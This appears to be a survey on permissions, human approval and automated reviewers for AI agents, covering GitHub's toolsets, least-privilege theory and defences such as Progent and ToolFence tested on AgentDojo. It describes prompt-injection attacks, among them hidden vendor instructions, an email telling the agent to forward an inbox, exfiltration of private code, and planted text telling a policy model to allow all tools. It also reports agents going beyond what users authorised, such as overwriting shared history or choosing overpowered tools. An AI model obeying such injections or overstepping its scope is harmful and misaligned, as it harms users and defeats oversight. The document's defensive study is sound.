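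People who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The difference remained after adjusting for how much people used agents. But developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but they suggest that carefully reviewing an agent's output is no substitute for reviewing its actions.

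### Studies that plant harmful requests

To measure how many harmful requests people miss, researchers plant some. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This difference is the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue in people using agents.

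In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless on their own. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the approver can detect the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

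Eighty volunteers each saw one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests. The first display gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but summed up the effect in a statement, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

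| Study and display | Harmful requests per person | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompt | 1 in a session | 86% |
| Yan, separate decision on each action | 7 of 18 | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues, exact arguments | 6 of 12 | 43% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 6 of 12 | 33% |
| Hossain and colleagues, statement of effects | 6 of 12 | 24% |

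Better displays clearly helped, but people took longer to decide. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the full log and 33 with the statement of effects. Approval of harmless requests fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Whether the statement works better than the log is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more.

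The much higher figure in Anthropic's study probably has to do with how rare the dangerous command was. People who see a harmful request every other time learn to look for them, and real approvers don't get that practice. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so the study may exaggerate how careless people are with their own files. If the study's catch rate held in the example of 1,000 requests, the approver would stop only one or two of the ten harmful ones, and nearly all of the 70 refusals would be of harmless requests.

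### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer, usually a second language model, can decide whether to approve a call in a person's place. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's terminal sessions now start in such a mode, called auto mode, on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no review. Other calls, such as shell commands, go through a fast check that is biased towards blocking. If this check flags a call, the model examines it again and reasons before deciding.

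The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it, or tool results, which could contain a prompt injection. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the host prompts the user.

The reviewer's often-quoted catch rate of 83% comes from a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The reviewer missed about nine of them (17%), but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4%, whereas the fast check alone would have blocked 8.5%. At these rates, if ten of 1,000 calls were harmful, the reviewer would catch about eight, miss two and wrongly block four harmless ones.

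In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic couldn't fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions without causing worse problems elsewhere.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that the other 11% would still have run. Anthropic itself advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

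An independent test gave much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on tasks such as deleting old files and restarting services. The automatic reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of in-scope actions.

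The main reason was that nobody had told the reviewers the scope. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the user's request nor in earlier tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit. A reviewer with only the written request has to guess whose files to spare, which a real user would know.

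Yang and colleagues then added a short statement of the limits to each request and resubmitted the same actions. The reviewers now approved between 8% and 26% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked at most 3% of the authorised ones. Switching to a stronger model had not helped as much. When the agents received the statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. An operator who relies on an automatic reviewer should therefore give both the reviewer and the agent a written statement of the limits.

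A reviewer like the one in auto mode would probably have trouble judging the support agent's refunds. The agent gets the customer's complaint from the output of read_inbox, which the reviewer can't see, so every refund would look like something no user had requested. The operator would have to give the reviewer the company's refund rules and a trusted copy of the invoice.

### Code that contains several calls

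Some agents write a short program that calls several tools instead of writing one call at a time. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes CUGA, IBM's open-source agent, which scans each program before running it. If the program calls a tool on the operator's list, CUGA pauses until a person confirms. In a demonstration, a reworded request gets past an earlier filter and the agent writes code to delete a database, but the pause lets a person stop it.

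The scan shows which tools a program names, but not how often it will call them or with what arguments. Suppose the support agent writes a program that looks up every customer affected by an outage and calls issue_refund for each. The name issue_refund appears once in the code, but the program might make 400 refunds, and the list of customers doesn't exist until the program runs. A scan can also miss a call if the program builds the tool's name while running, just as Takashita's word list missed forbidden calls under other names.

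The host could instead pause the program each time it reaches a call that needs approval. The approver would see the exact arguments, but might face 400 requests. If she noticed a mistake at the thirtieth refund, the program would already have refunded 29 customers.

In this case, it is better to run the program first with a stand-in for `issue_refund` that only records each intended refund. The approver can then check the whole list and its total, and the host can tie her approval to a digest of that list. This works only if the program doesn't need the real result of one call to choose the next. For instance, if the program sends a different email whenever a refund fails, a trial run can't show which emails it will send.

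Anthropic's reviewer is also designed to assess the combined effect of several steps. It treats a chain of shell commands as one action, and if the agent writes a script to a file and then runs it, the reviewer evaluates the script's contents.

### Gating all of Billing or only its changes

Under the support agent's policy, the approver has to decide on every call to read_invoice as well as on refunds and plan changes. Suppose the agent needs to read 60 invoices, issue eight refunds and change four plans in one day. Requiring approval for the whole module produces 72 requests, which take about 40 minutes at 33 seconds per decision. Requiring it only for the two functions that change something would reduce this to 12 requests and about seven minutes.

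Both gates cover the same 12 changes, but the wider one mixes them with 60 requests to read an invoice. Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 prompts, so the extra requests could easily make the approver worse at judging refunds. She might notice the agent opening someone else's invoice, but the host can prevent that more reliably by returning only the sender's own invoices. Gating only the changes is therefore the better choice here, whether the operator splits Billing in two or sets rules for single functions.

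A rough calculation helps to decide which calls deserve a person's time. Let *q* be the probability that a request is harmful, *c* the probability that the approver catches a harmful one, *L* the loss if it runs, and *t* the cost of the approver's time. If we ignore the cost of refusing proper requests, asking is worthwhile when

*q* × *c* × *L* > *t*

If 1% of refund requests are improper and the approver catches half of those, asking her about a $60 refund saves 30 cents on average. At $30 an hour, 33 seconds of her time cost about 28 cents, so requiring approval barely pays for itself. For a $600 refund, it saves $3. The probability *c* that she catches an improper request is also likely to fall as requests become more frequent, so asking about small refunds is likely to make her miss more of the improper large ones.

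The UT Austin lecture similarly recommends running reads and local, reversible edits automatically, requiring exact approval for effects such as sending email, and requiring two people or a special emergency procedure for irreversible ones such as deleting data. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would rarely interrupt anyone, since Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public API appeared to be irreversible.

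The approver must also be able to understand the request. Anthropic launched Claude Code with approval prompts because its users were mostly developers, who could read the commands. Claude Cowork is for office workers, and the company decided they shouldn't have to judge shell commands, so it gave Cowork fixed limits instead. A billing manager can check a $60 refund against the invoice and the customer's complaint, but she can't tell from a request for run_script whether the script is safe. An engineer could, but would have to read every script, so the operator should not give the agent access to run_script.

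## Choosing between whole modules and single functions

If the operator requires approval for refunds and plan changes but not for reading invoices, the approver gets 60 fewer requests a day. But Billing no longer has a single setting. The operator can add more exceptions, up to a separate rule for each of the twelve functions. Each new rule can bring the policy closer to what the agent's work requires, but somebody has to write it, check it and keep it up to date.

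### One email under three policies

Suppose a customer asks why her last invoice was higher than usual, and the host gives the agent the text of her email. To answer, the agent needs find_customer, read_invoice and send_reply. Let *T* be the set of functions a task needs, and let *D* be the agent's direct reach. Any function in *D* but not in *T* is a surplus permission. If *D* lacks any function in *T*, the policy blocks legitimate work.

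| Policy | Decisions | Functions in *D* | Surplus | Needless approval requests | Functions that can run, counting indirect calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings for four modules | 4 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| The same, with Billing read-only | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| One rule per function | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Under the original policy, the surplus consists of read_history, read_inbox, draft_reply, issue_refund and change_plan, and the agent has to ask for approval to read the invoice. Making Billing read-only removes the need for that approval. It also removes issue_refund and change_plan, the two surplus functions that could do the most damage. Without change_plan, the agent has no indirect route into the Admin module. However, if the customer is right about the invoice, the agent can't refund her.

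Twelve separate rules remove all the surplus access, but the agent can still use send_reply to send any text to any address. Only a rule about the function's arguments could prevent that.

The policy without surplus also fits only one kind of email. If the same agent handles refunds too, even a fixed policy with finer rules has to permit issue_refund, which is surplus for every email that isn't about refunds.

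### What finer rules gain and cost

The main argument for fine-grained rules is that agents use permissions they don't need. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a benchmark of 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the eleven agents tested chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases. An attacker who steers the agent can use the extra permissions too. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that a system should decide whether to allow each action when the agent attempts it, instead of trusting the agent broadly in advance.

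A policy made of coarse rules is more likely to be entirely correct because it has fewer rules. Suppose an operator has a 2% chance of getting any one rule wrong, independently of the others. The chance that the whole policy is correct is 92% with four rules, 78% with twelve and 45% with forty. But a wrong rule for one of the support agent's modules affects three functions on average, so the expected number of functions with the wrong setting is 0.24 whether the operator writes four module rules or twelve function rules.

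Coarse rules are therefore better in this comparison only if people take less care over each rule when there are more of them, which they probably do. A manager can read four settings and object to one, but is likely to skim forty. The studies of approval fatigue suggest the same, although they measured how people answer requests, not how they write policies.

People also neglect rules after writing them. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* examines 6,145 configuration files for coding agents in public code repositories. Of these, 58% had no recorded changes after they were added. Many of the files were fairly new, but even after an adjustment for age, people changed them less often than the files that define automated workflows in the same repositories (0.4 changes a month against 0.6).

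Fewer than 1% of the agent files declared any limits on permissions, compared with 33% of the workflow files. The figure for agents is rough, because the program that searched for these declarations found only 31 genuine ones. Authors who can declare limits often don't declare tight ones. Parkinson and colleagues cite an earlier study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. An operator who plans to write forty precise rules should consider whether anyone will maintain them.

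Rules for single functions can also distract a reviewer from how permissions combine. Someone who checks the support agent's functions one at a time will find good reasons to allow both find_customer and send_reply, although together they can leak a customer's address. Parisel (2026) makes this argument about groups of agents in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*. An agent that can't read sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access to it.

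When two agents' combined permissions span enough of the organisation, Parisel proposes drawing an arrow from one to the other if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can communicate. A reviewer then examines what each agent could cause through the others. This produces a list of combinations worth investigating, but an arrow doesn't show that an attack along it would work. So far the theory is supported only by an illustrative example, but the problem it addresses is real, and dividing permissions more finely doesn't solve it.

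### GitHub's toolsets

GitHub's MCP server offers settings at several levels of detail. It groups its tools into toolsets, mostly by subject, such as issues (reports of bugs and other tasks) or pull requests (proposed changes to code). In its June documentation, GitHub (2026) lists 20 toolsets, five of which are on by default. If the user signs in with a classic access token that has only the general repository permission, the default toolsets offer 39 tools, 16 of which can write.

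| Default toolset | Tools that read | Tools that write |
|---|---|---|
| context | 1 | 0 |
| repos | 13 | 6 |
| issues | 5 | 3 |
| pull_requests | 3 | 7 |
| users | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 16 |

Parkinson and colleagues arrived at nearly the same numbers for the August version, about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. In their example, an agent summarising the open issues in one repository needs two read-only tools. The default toolsets also give it 37 tools it doesn't need. Turning on the server's read-only mode takes one decision and reduces that surplus to 21, none of which can write.

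Read-only mode covers the whole server and overrides every other choice, so a write tool stays unavailable even if the operator requests it by name. This makes the mode easy to audit. But an operator who wants the agent to edit issues but only read code can't use it and has to list individual tools instead.

GitHub added the option to select individual tools in December 2025, after usage data showed that some of the most popular ones belonged to different toolsets. An agent that needed only get_file_contents and pull_request_read had to load two toolsets with 27 tools between them. Operators can now combine toolsets with individual tools, for example by enabling the whole pull_requests toolset and adding one tool for editing issues.

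None of these settings limits which repositories the agent can use. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, the user has access to 50 repositories and the classic token covers them all, so an agent with only the two tools it needs can still use 49 repositories it doesn't need. A count of surplus functions doesn't include this extra access. A newer type of token can restrict the agent to reading one repository, but the user's next task may be to fix code in another.

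GitHub's server also has a lockdown mode, which withholds issues, pull requests and comments in public repositories if their author doesn't have permission to change the code. This keeps many strangers' instructions away from the agent. Restricting toolsets could do the same only by also removing content that colleagues write.

Even a rule for a single tool can be coarse, because one tool may do several things. GitHub's label_write creates, updates or deletes a label, depending on an argument named "method". An operator who can only allow or block whole tools can't let an agent create labels without also letting it delete them. GitHub has a good reason to combine functions, because tool definitions take up space in the model's context window. When it replaced its tools for managing projects with three broader ones in January 2026, it saved about 23,000 tokens.

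Some GitHub developers want to reverse this for agents that need tighter limits. In April 2026, *OSS granular PRs and issues toolsets* (mattdholloway, 2026) proposed two optional toolsets that split the broad tools for issues and pull requests into single-purpose tools. The June list of toolsets doesn't include them.

### When a module gains a function

The two toolsets grew from 27 tools in December 2025 to 29 by June 2026. An operator who had enabled both would have given the agent the additional tools without deciding to. Whether this matters depends on the module's setting.

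Suppose the company's programmers add a function named write_off_debt to the Billing module. An agent with no access to the module can't call the function, and neither can one with read-only access, provided someone has correctly classified the function as one that changes data. If the agent needs approval, the approver sees an unfamiliar request and can object. Only full access lets the agent use the function immediately. Restricting a whole module therefore works well, but granting full access to one is risky because it also covers functions added later.

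When a policy sets a rule for each function, a newly added function has no rule yet, so the policy's default applies. If the default is to refuse, the agent can't use the new function until somebody permits it, which may hold up legitimate work. If the default is to allow, the agent can use the function before anyone has permitted it, which is also a weakness of full access, and the long list of rules may give the operator false confidence.

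These considerations favour combining the two approaches. The operator can close whole modules, including any added later, and list individual functions in the modules that the agent uses without approval. For the support agent, this means one rule for Admin and separate rules for draft_reply and send_reply, so a function added later to mail every customer would start out closed.

An operator can also let the vendor choose the modules. GitHub (2025) introduced the keyword "default", which stands for whichever toolsets are currently in the company's standard configuration. Operators can't always tell which tools those are. GitHub's guide to configuring toolsets lists three default toolsets, while the server's own documentation lists five. When GitHub's maintainers announced the shorter default list, they said it left out sub-issues, pull request reviews and releases. By June 2026, the default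 toolsets contained tools for all three.

Renaming causes trouble mainly for rules that name single functions. If an operator lists a tool that doesn't exist, GitHub's server refuses to start, so the mistake is hard to miss. The server also accepts the old names of renamed tools, which keeps policies working. But if an old name now refers to a broader tool, the policy allows more than it did before.

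### Drawing modules by consequence

The support agent's modules are grouped by the subject of the data, which is also how programmers tend to organise code. An operator could instead group functions by what happens when the agent misuses them. Unlike splitting a package for an enclosure, this doesn't require rewriting code, because the host can keep its own map of functions to modules.

The smallest change is to split Billing into one module for reading data and one for changing it, which takes five decisions instead of four. Regrouping all twelve functions can give a better result without adding any decisions.

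| Module | Functions | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | find_customer, read_history, read_invoice, read_inbox | full access |
| Correspond | draft_reply, send_reply | full access |
| Change accounts | update_address, issue_refund, change_plan | approval-gated |
| Administer | read_log, run_script, delete_account | no access |

The agent can now answer the invoice question without approval, and it can still issue a refund if a person approves. It can also correct an address with approval, which the original policy ruled out. The surplus for the invoice question has risen from five functions to six, but three of the six need approval, including the address correction. A count of surplus functions is a poor guide when the functions differ so much in the harm they can do. The route from change_plan into the Admin functions remains open.

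When modules group functions by their consequences, a change to a function's code can put it in the wrong module. If a programmer makes find_customer merge duplicate records, it no longer belongs in "Look up", and somebody has to notice. Modules grouped by subject are more stable, since the function still concerns customer records. They also make responsibility clearer, because the team that owns the billing code can answer for everything in Billing. Consequences are still usually the better basis for permissions, because the operator is deciding how much harm to risk.

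*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* groups permissions into five tiers by the kind of work an agent does, and each agent gets one tier.

| Tier | Intended work | Changes to files | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| readonly | exploring and reviewing code | none | no |
| scribe | writing documentation and scan results | only in declared folders | no |
| operations | version control, testing and deployment | yes | yes |
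| specialist | coding and analysis | yes | yes |
| orchestrator | coordinating the work | yes | yes |

Making one decision per agent is even simpler than making one per module, and a program checks the tier when a developer installs the agent, before any model runs. The difference between scribe and operations matters most, because the top three tiers all include a shell, which can run arbitrary commands, so the distinctions between them offer little protection against an agent that goes wrong. A documentation agent that also has to run a test must move up from scribe to a tier with a shell, and it then loses the check that confines its writing to certain folders, which applies only to scribe.

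In every tier, the system also blocks certain dangerous commands, such as downloading a script and running it immediately. Tests confirmed that the checks catch deliberate violations, but did not measure whether developers work better or more safely with the tiers.

The paper ranks the tiers from least to most privileged, but readonly agents may use approved MCP tools and scribe agents may not use any. Neither tier includes all of the other's permissions, so it isn't obvious which is less privileged.

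### When no permission set is the smallest

The principle of least privilege seems to assume that every task has one smallest sufficient set of permissions. This is true if each function has its own permission, because the smallest set is then *T*, the set of functions the task needs. It is also true if the operator opens or closes modules that don't overlap, because the agent needs exactly those modules that contain a member of *T*. The assumption can fail when permissions come in overlapping bundles.

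Suppose the support company has two ready-made roles. A refund clerk can use read_invoice and issue_refund, and an auditor can use read_invoice, read_history and read_log. An agent that only has to read an invoice could take either role. The clerk's role contains fewer functions, but the auditor's role can't change anything. Both roles are minimal, meaning that no other available role would be sufficient with only some of the same functions.

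Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often a task has several minimal sets of permissions and no smallest one, using the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. The companies' tables list the operations each permission allows. Xu generated tasks by grouping related operations and computed every minimal set of permissions that covered each task. About 30% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, had no smallest set, compared with 3.2% for Google's services. The tasks didn't come from records of real agents, so the percentages describe the permission tables, not how often agents meet the problem.

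One of the Microsoft tasks is to list and create the records that allow one application to act for users in another. A program can do this with a broad permission for the company directory, which reaches 355 endpoints (operations at particular web addresses), or with a specialised permission that reaches 11, including at least one that the broad permission doesn't. Microsoft rates each permission's privilege from 1 to 4 and gives both of these a 4, so an operator who relied on the rating would see no difference between them.

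The rating's four levels are too coarse to choose between grants, and two permissions often get the same level even when one is clearly smaller. In the two main ways of signing in to Graph, 67% and 74% of the pairs in which neither set was smaller got the same level, as did 61% of the pairs in which one set contained the other.

A finer scale wouldn't settle every case, because the right choice can depend on what the operator fears. An agent that needs to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, can use a BigQuery permission that covers 286 operations, 144 of which change something. It can instead use a read-only permission for Google's whole cloud platform, which covers 565 operations. Xu counts 61 of these as changing something, judging mainly by the type of web request, so some may only read. The BigQuery permission exposes less data but allows more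 changes.

Xu compared permission sets by how many operations they allow, how many of those operations change something, how many services they reach and whether they include administrative functions. Two of these measures gave different answers about which set was smaller in 29% of the incomparable Google pairs and 16% to 23% of the Microsoft ones.

Xu also asked six language models to choose the permission set that granted the least extra authority, from lists that mixed minimal sets with larger ones. They picked a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, so they would score almost perfectly on a test for surplus permissions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the model's choice on all four measures and better on at least one.

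When every option was minimal, the models chose the one with the fewest operations 55% of the time if they saw only the permissions' names, and 80% of the time if they also saw how many operations each option allowed. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves a grant, and these results suggest also showing how many operations each alternative allows.

About half of the incomparable pairs arise because one permission allows more operations in a small area, while the other allows fewer operations over a larger one. A vendor could remove such a pair by adding a permission for only the operations the two share. Google's permissions are mostly finer than Microsoft's, which probably explains why Google's tasks have this problem much less often. Finer permissions make it easier to say what least privilege requires, even if they are more work to manage.

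### Permissions that expand for a task and shrink again

An agent can also start with few permissions and request more as it needs them. Xu simulated this with 23,448 sequences of Google operations. Choosing the narrowest permission at each step led to the smallest possible set of permissions overall in about 99% of cases.

Parkinson and colleagues develop this idea into what they call elastic least privilege. The agent always has a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, which is the most access the agent can get without a policy change, and the organisation sets a ceiling, which forbids certain combinations of permissions. Within these limits, the agent borrows permissions for a fixed time, and each one uses part of a budget that refills slowly. The agent sees how much each permission would use before it chooses a tool, and it can return a permission early to use less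 of the budget. A separate program issues and withdraws the permissions, so the limits hold even if the model ignores these amounts.

The cost per minute of the borrowed permissions is

*s* × Σ *h w*

where the sum runs over the permissions. The weight *w* reflects power and might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor *s* depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. If the session already has a share *φ* of the properties in that combination, then *s* = 1/(1 − *φ*).

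In the paper's example, the ceiling forbids an agent to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. The agent reads issues that strangers can write, so it has one of the three properties from the start and *s* is 1.5. To repair a public project, it first borrows permission to read the code, at 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later it also borrows permission to write, which adds a second property. *s* rises to 3 and the rate rises to about 14 units a minute. The agent finishes after another six minutes and returns both permissions, having used 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

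The example continues with a prompt injection that instructs the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to one private repository after another, and each request takes more of its budget than the last. After eight repositories, it has too little left for a ninth. Ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the agent loses access to them all. When it tries to publish the code, the ceiling blocks it because the session has already combined untrusted input with sensitive data. The block remains after the agent loses access to the repositories, since the model may still have their contents in its context.

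The ceiling, not the budget, prevented the leak. A budget limits how long an agent has access, but an agent can copy a secret in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that owners forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one. They have not yet built the system, and they chose the numbers in the example to show how it would behave. It is unclear whether agents would respond sensibly to the prices. They might ignore them or save budget by leaving the task unfinished.

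The support agent would hit the ceiling on almost every email, because its job combines all three properties. The owner would have to approve each reply or grant a standing exception, which would remove the main protection. Elastic permissions suit an agent whose tasks vary widely, such as a coding assistant, better than one that needs the same dangerous combination all day.

The scheme also relies on the issuing program to account for everything the agent can cause. If change_plan runs a script with Billing's credentials, an agent that should only be able to change a plan also gets the use of an administrator's powers.

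## Rules for single calls and what tests of them show

Even with a separate rule for each function, the support agent can use send_reply to send any text to any address. Researchers have built systems with narrower rules, which depend on the current task, the step the agent has reached or the arguments of the call. Nobody could write such rules by hand for every email, so a program or a language model usually writes them.

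### From a task's functions to a call's arguments

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the simplest of these systems, fixes the permissions for a whole task. It is for agents that work in a user's own online accounts. Zhu and colleagues object that hand-written policies require security expertise, and that asking a language model to confine an agent gives no firm guarantee. According to Xu, their system works out which account permissions include which others, chooses the set with the lowest total cost for the task, and asks the user to approve it. Xu adds that *MiniScope* doesn't discuss whether the best set is unique. When a task has no smallest set, the cost model determines whether the agent gets broad reading rights or narrower rights to make changes.

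According to a summary by Parkinson and colleagues, a second system, AgenTRIM, restricts which tools the agent can see at each step. A host with such rules could withhold issue_refund from the support agent until the agent has read the invoice.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds conditions on a call's arguments. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email "TODOs for the week" requests. A language model writes a first policy from the user's request, permitting only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes to permit reading the last 20 emails and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to permit only messages to that name. One of the 20 emails contains an injected instruction to forward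 the inbox to a stranger. No rule permits send_email, so the host blocks the call.

An injected instruction could also try to change the policy itself. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that a policy *P* permits, and let *P′* be the proposed replacement. A solver, which settles such logical questions exactly, checks whether

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

If the solver finds that a new policy permits no calls that the old one didn't, the host applies it at once. Otherwise someone has to approve it, so the set of permitted calls can't grow without approval. In tests, 6% of the updates needed approval. The solver checks only whether a policy has grown, and the approver still has to judge whether it should. In the example, the reason for the expansion comes from an email.

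The types of rule can be compared on the support agent's refund of $60 on invoice 8812.

| What the rule fixes | Refund before reading the invoice | Refund of $600 | Second refund of $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions for the task | runs | runs | runs |
| Functions for each step | does not run | runs | runs if the step isn't over |
| Arguments | runs | does not run | runs |
| Step, arguments and number of uses | does not run | does not run | does not run |

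### One payment in ToolFence

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, combine all three limits in the last row. Their system also writes its first permissions before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay:

1. Before the agent starts, a separate model receives the user's request and the definitions of tools that the host has reviewed. It sees no emails, web pages or tool results.
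2. This model writes a permission for one call to send_money, with BillPay as the recipient and $100 as the amount. It points to the words in the request that justify the permission, and the host checks them against the request.
3. The agent starts work and eventually writes a call to send_money. A monitor that uses no language model compares the call with the permission.
4. If the call matches, the host reserves the permission's single use and makes the payment. Once the payment succeeds, the use is spent.

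In step 3, the monitor allows the call only if

stage fits ∧ tool and effect match ∧ arguments match ∧ uses left > 0

where ∧ means "and". If an injected message persuades the agent to pay Mallory instead, the recipient doesn't match and the call fails. A second payment to BillPay fails too, because no uses are left. The name Mallory may well be in the agent's data, but data from a tool can't create a permission.

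Often the request doesn't name the recipient, as when the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file. The permission can instead require the recipient to come from the output of the tool that read the file, so an account number from an email would fail the check. This protects the user only if the bill is genuine, because an attacker who can edit the file can choose the recipient. The permission can leave a third kind of argument, such as the wording of a message, to the agent.

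The support agent doesn't fit this design neatly because the requests it handles come from strangers. Its operator could still write standing permissions of the same form, such as one that limits find_customer to the verified sender's address.

The first set of permissions may lack something the task needs. For example, an agent asked to reply with a file from a cloud drive may have to search the drive first. ToolFence then sends the user's request and the general form of the missing permission to another isolated model. If that model approves the permission, the agent proposes the call again and the monitor checks it as usual.

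### AgentDojo and fixed attacks

The common test for such systems is AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates banking, travel booking, office work and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attack goals. The agent works on an ordinary task while a file, message or web page contains planted text meant to steer it towards an attack goal. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the task and whether the attack succeeded.

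Li and colleagues paired the tasks with the attack goals in each setting, which gave 629 combinations. In 524 of them, the attack needs a tool that the task doesn't. In 85, the attack needs only the task's own tools, with different arguments. The other 20 fit neither group. A list that allows only the functions each task needs would therefore permit 14% of the 609 attacks that could be classified. In banking the share is 29%, because many of the tasks already involve a payment.

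The table gives the main results for Progent and ToolFence. ASB (Agent Security Bench) puts attack instructions in tool results and, in the ToolFence test, also in the agent's memory. MCPTox puts them in tool descriptions, and AgentLAB spreads an attack over many steps.

| System and benchmark | Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the system | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with it |
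|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9%, 1.0% | about the same |
| Progent, ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3%, 3.9% | about the same |
| ToolFence, AgentDojo | Qwen3-max | 21.2%, 0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| ToolFence, ASB | Qwen3-max | 40.2%, 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| ToolFence, MCPTox | Qwen3-max | 38.1%, 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
| ToolFence, AgentLAB | Qwen3-max | 76.3%, 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

The Progent figures in the table are mostly of historical interest because they come from tests with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% with it. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that one of AgentDojo's standard attacks never worked against their undefended agent. An attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that a defence works if the agent's model is recent.

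Both research groups also tested a filter that checks only tool names. A model picks the tools for the task in advance, and the agent can't use any others. With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, the filter cut successful attacks to 1.5%, but the agent completed only 48.3% of ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues attribute these results to the filter not checking arguments, which means it can only allow or block a tool completely. That explains the remaining attacks better than the lost tasks. The filter also can't add a tool that the agent turns out to need.

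Li and colleagues separated these two effects by removing parts of ToolFence, using Llama 3.3 70B on ASB. Without the checks on arguments, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the option to add permissions to the policy, that share stayed at about 5%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%.

They also ran the monitor on 285 unauthorised calls, adding one check at a time. Checking tool names alone blocked 31 of the calls, while all the checks together blocked 280 and let all 227 legitimate calls through. The difference is partly due to the test's design, because the checks on the task's stage and the number of uses accounted for 226 of the blocked calls, and the researchers had added violations of exactly these two kinds to the test. Of the other 59 calls, the check on tool names blocked 31 and a check on where each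 argument came from blocked another 23.

A shorter list of tools can be enough when the danger comes from a tool the agent doesn't need. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a small test in which agents behaved unsafely in 40% of runs, often by using a more powerful tool than they needed. A shorter list reduced the unsafe runs to zero, but task success dropped by 10%.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

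All the attacks in the table were set in advance and did not change in response to the defence. A real attacker can find out how a defence works and look for a way around it.

Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent. The first planted text addressed to the model that updates the policy, telling it to allow all tools. The second added a reminder to permit whatever the attack needed. The third used AgentVigil, a program that searches automatically for effective injections. They also had the host approve every expansion of the policy, to simulate a careless user. The attacks succeeded only slightly more often than before.

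This is encouraging because Progent's formal guarantee doesn't hold under automatic approval, so the policy model has to resist the attacks itself. But three methods don't cover everything a patient attacker would try. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points to the same weakness, which is that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the update mechanism to loosen the policy.

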